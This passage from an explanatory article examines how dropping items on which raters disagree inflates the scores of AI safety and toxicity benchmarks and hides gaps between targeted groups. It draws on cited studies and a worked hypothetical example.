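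*ReasoningShield* (2025), a collection for detecting unsafe content in models' written reasoning, keeps only samples on which its experts reached a final consensus. It is unclear how many samples this rule removed. It probably most affects the label "potentially harmful", which covers reasoning that implies something risky without clearly rejecting it.

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a filter that uses language models as judges to clean data for building safety classifiers. The filter drops an example if the judges reach no majority, or if it is labeled "unsafe" but the judges don't identify it as unsafe. In a test set, the same rule would delete the harmful items that models fail to recognize.

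How many cases a unanimity rule removes depends heavily on who the judges are and how many there are. Two people labeled 27,819 cases for *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) and disagreed on 4,032 (14.5%), which went to further review instead of being dropped. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judge models, two of them small, all agreed on only about 22% of responses. The study used majority votes; a unanimity rule would have deleted nearly four-fifths of the responses. The rule also removes more cases as judges are added. On 100 posts that Arhin and colleagues relabeled, two raters agreed on 81%, but all five agreed on only 56%.

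The items raters dispute are often the ones that test builders worked hardest to create. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test, includes responses written to fall near the boundary of a safety rule. Individual raters matched the test's labels on 72.6% of these responses, a lower rate than for the test's requests. A filter that removes items with low rater agreement would therefore delete more of the boundary cases and leave an easier test.

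### How dropping disputed posts raises a detection rate

In a hypothetical moderation test of 1,000 posts, members of the targeted groups call 400 harmful and 600 harmless. Non-members agree on 280 of the harmful posts and 500 of the harmless ones, so members and non-members disagree on the other 220.

When members and non-members disagree, the moderation model's labels usually match those of non-members. The model flags 90% of the posts that everyone calls harmful, 40% of those that only non-members call harmful, 30% of those that only members call harmful, and 4% of those that everyone calls harmless.

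| Disputed posts | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with members' labels | 288 of 400 (72%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Kept, with non-members' labels | 292 of 380 (77%) | 56 of 620 (9%) |
| Dropped | 252 of 280 (90%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |

Dropping the disputed posts raises the detection rate by 18 points if the members are right and by 13 points if the non-members are. Either way, a company that relied on the 90% would be overconfident, because users will keep writing posts like the disputed ones.

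Filtering can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose 100 of the 400 harmful posts target group M and 300 target group N, and 60 of the posts about each group are disputed. The model catches 54% of the harmful posts about M and 78% of those about N. After the builder drops the disputed posts, the model catches 90% of the remaining harmful posts about each group.

### Has anyone measured the inflation directly?

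No published study seems to have removed the disputed items from a safety benchmark and worked out how much of the resulting rise in scores was undeserved. The closest evidence comes from *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), which examined tests of offensive-tweet detection and found that F1 scores rose with agreement among raters. Most systems in a 2020 competition had F1 scores above 0.90, which the study attributes mostly to the large share of tweets with unanimous labels.

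In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a study of conversation quality, five people labeled each response, and a language-model judge was scored on whether it matched the most common label. It did so on 93% of the responses with unanimous labels, 80% of those where three or four people agreed, and 75.5% of those where only two did. About a quarter of the responses were unanimous, so the judge's overall accuracy must be roughly 80% to 83%. Keeping only the unanimous responses would raise it by about 10 to 13 points.

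When cleaning removes posts whose toxicity ratings are disputed, the resulting rise in scores is often not all inflation, as with ambiguous claims in fact-checking tests. Anyone reporting a detection rate on disputed posts therefore needs to state whose judgment it uses.

### The case for filtering, and the replies

On tests with only three ratings per item, a single careless rater can create a false dispute. In DICES, 19 of 123 raters (15%) did poor work, for example by finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Aroyo and colleagues could remove those raters and keep every conversation, because each conversation had over a hundred ratings.

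Carelessness doesn't explain all of the remaining disagreement, since information about raters helps predict their answers. Fleisig and colleagues used a model to predict individual ratings of offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 4. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.88 points when it used only the text, and by 0.69 when it also used each rater's demographic details and answers to a short survey about online content.

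Unclear rules are a stronger reason to remove items, at least temporarily. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation model. The team found that vague instructions make raters rely on their own judgment and label inconsistently, which gives the model conflicting examples to learn from. They held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions. When a company enforces a single policy, a rater who judges a post by anything other than whether it breaks that policy is mistaken.

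But even here, the team relabeled doubtful training items instead of deleting them. A model flagged items when its predictions differed from the existing labels, and people audited a random sample of these. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, raters relabeled all the flagged items.

Clearer rules do not settle every dispute. Arhin and colleagues tried separate labels for strict, relaxed and in-group readings of a post. On 100 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, raters agreed unanimously on 64% to 67% under the new rules, compared with 75% for the original labels. The raters were the researchers themselves, so the comparison is rough. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the instructions for judge models made them agree more with one another but not with people. A builder who measures only consensus could mistake the increased agreement among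 models for better labels.

Another reason to filter disputed items is fairness to the models. If an item's answer key depends on which three people happened to rate it, two equally able models could get different scores by luck, and a developer could gain by imitating one pool of raters. Gordon and colleagues nevertheless object to removing such items, because doing so discards the most difficult cases and hides opinions that users still hold.

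Builders can keep disputed items without assigning each one a single correct label. ASSEBench, a safety test described in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), has a strict and a lenient human label for each item. Researchers can treat items as ambiguous when the two labels differ, and score those items separately.

When disputed cases are treated separately, a developer can exploit the choice of how to count them. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a moderation model from Alibaba with a "controversial" label, which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. In one comparison, the same model's F1 was 84.8 in strict mode and 40.5 in loose mode. The report's averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. A company using the model has to choose a mode before it knows which will do better, so its results could be worse than these averages.

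More raters help only if the builder uses them to measure disagreement. If 20% of people find a post harmful, three raters will unanimously call it harmless 51% of the time, and ten raters 11%. With three raters, a filter keeps about half of such posts as if they were undisputed and deletes most of the rest, and chance largely determines which posts it keeps.

Hiring enough members of every targeted group is expensive, so some researchers, including Fleisig and colleagues, predict their ratings instead. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in this approach. They tested 15 algorithms that predict individual raters' missing answers from the answers already available, using 46 collections of rated text on hate speech, politeness, emotion and other subjects.

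Predictions were worse for raters who disagreed more with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). For yes-or-no predictions of yes-or-no ratings, that means 2.5 more mistakes per 100. The number of ratings a person had given made no measurable difference. The study is correlational and did not measure safety scores, and careless raters would also be hard to predict. Still, the result suggests that predicted ratings are least reliable for the people whose views a majority vote already leaves out.

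Reporting scores by group doesn't require predicting anyone's opinion, but it needs enough items for each group. On ModelCitizens, OpenAI's moderation tool scored 73.8% on posts about women and 53.5% on posts about Black people. The test has only about 71 posts about Black people, so the margin of error for that score is about 12 points either way. Deleting disputed posts would leave even fewer posts for each group, with the largest losses among posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people, which drew the most disagreement.
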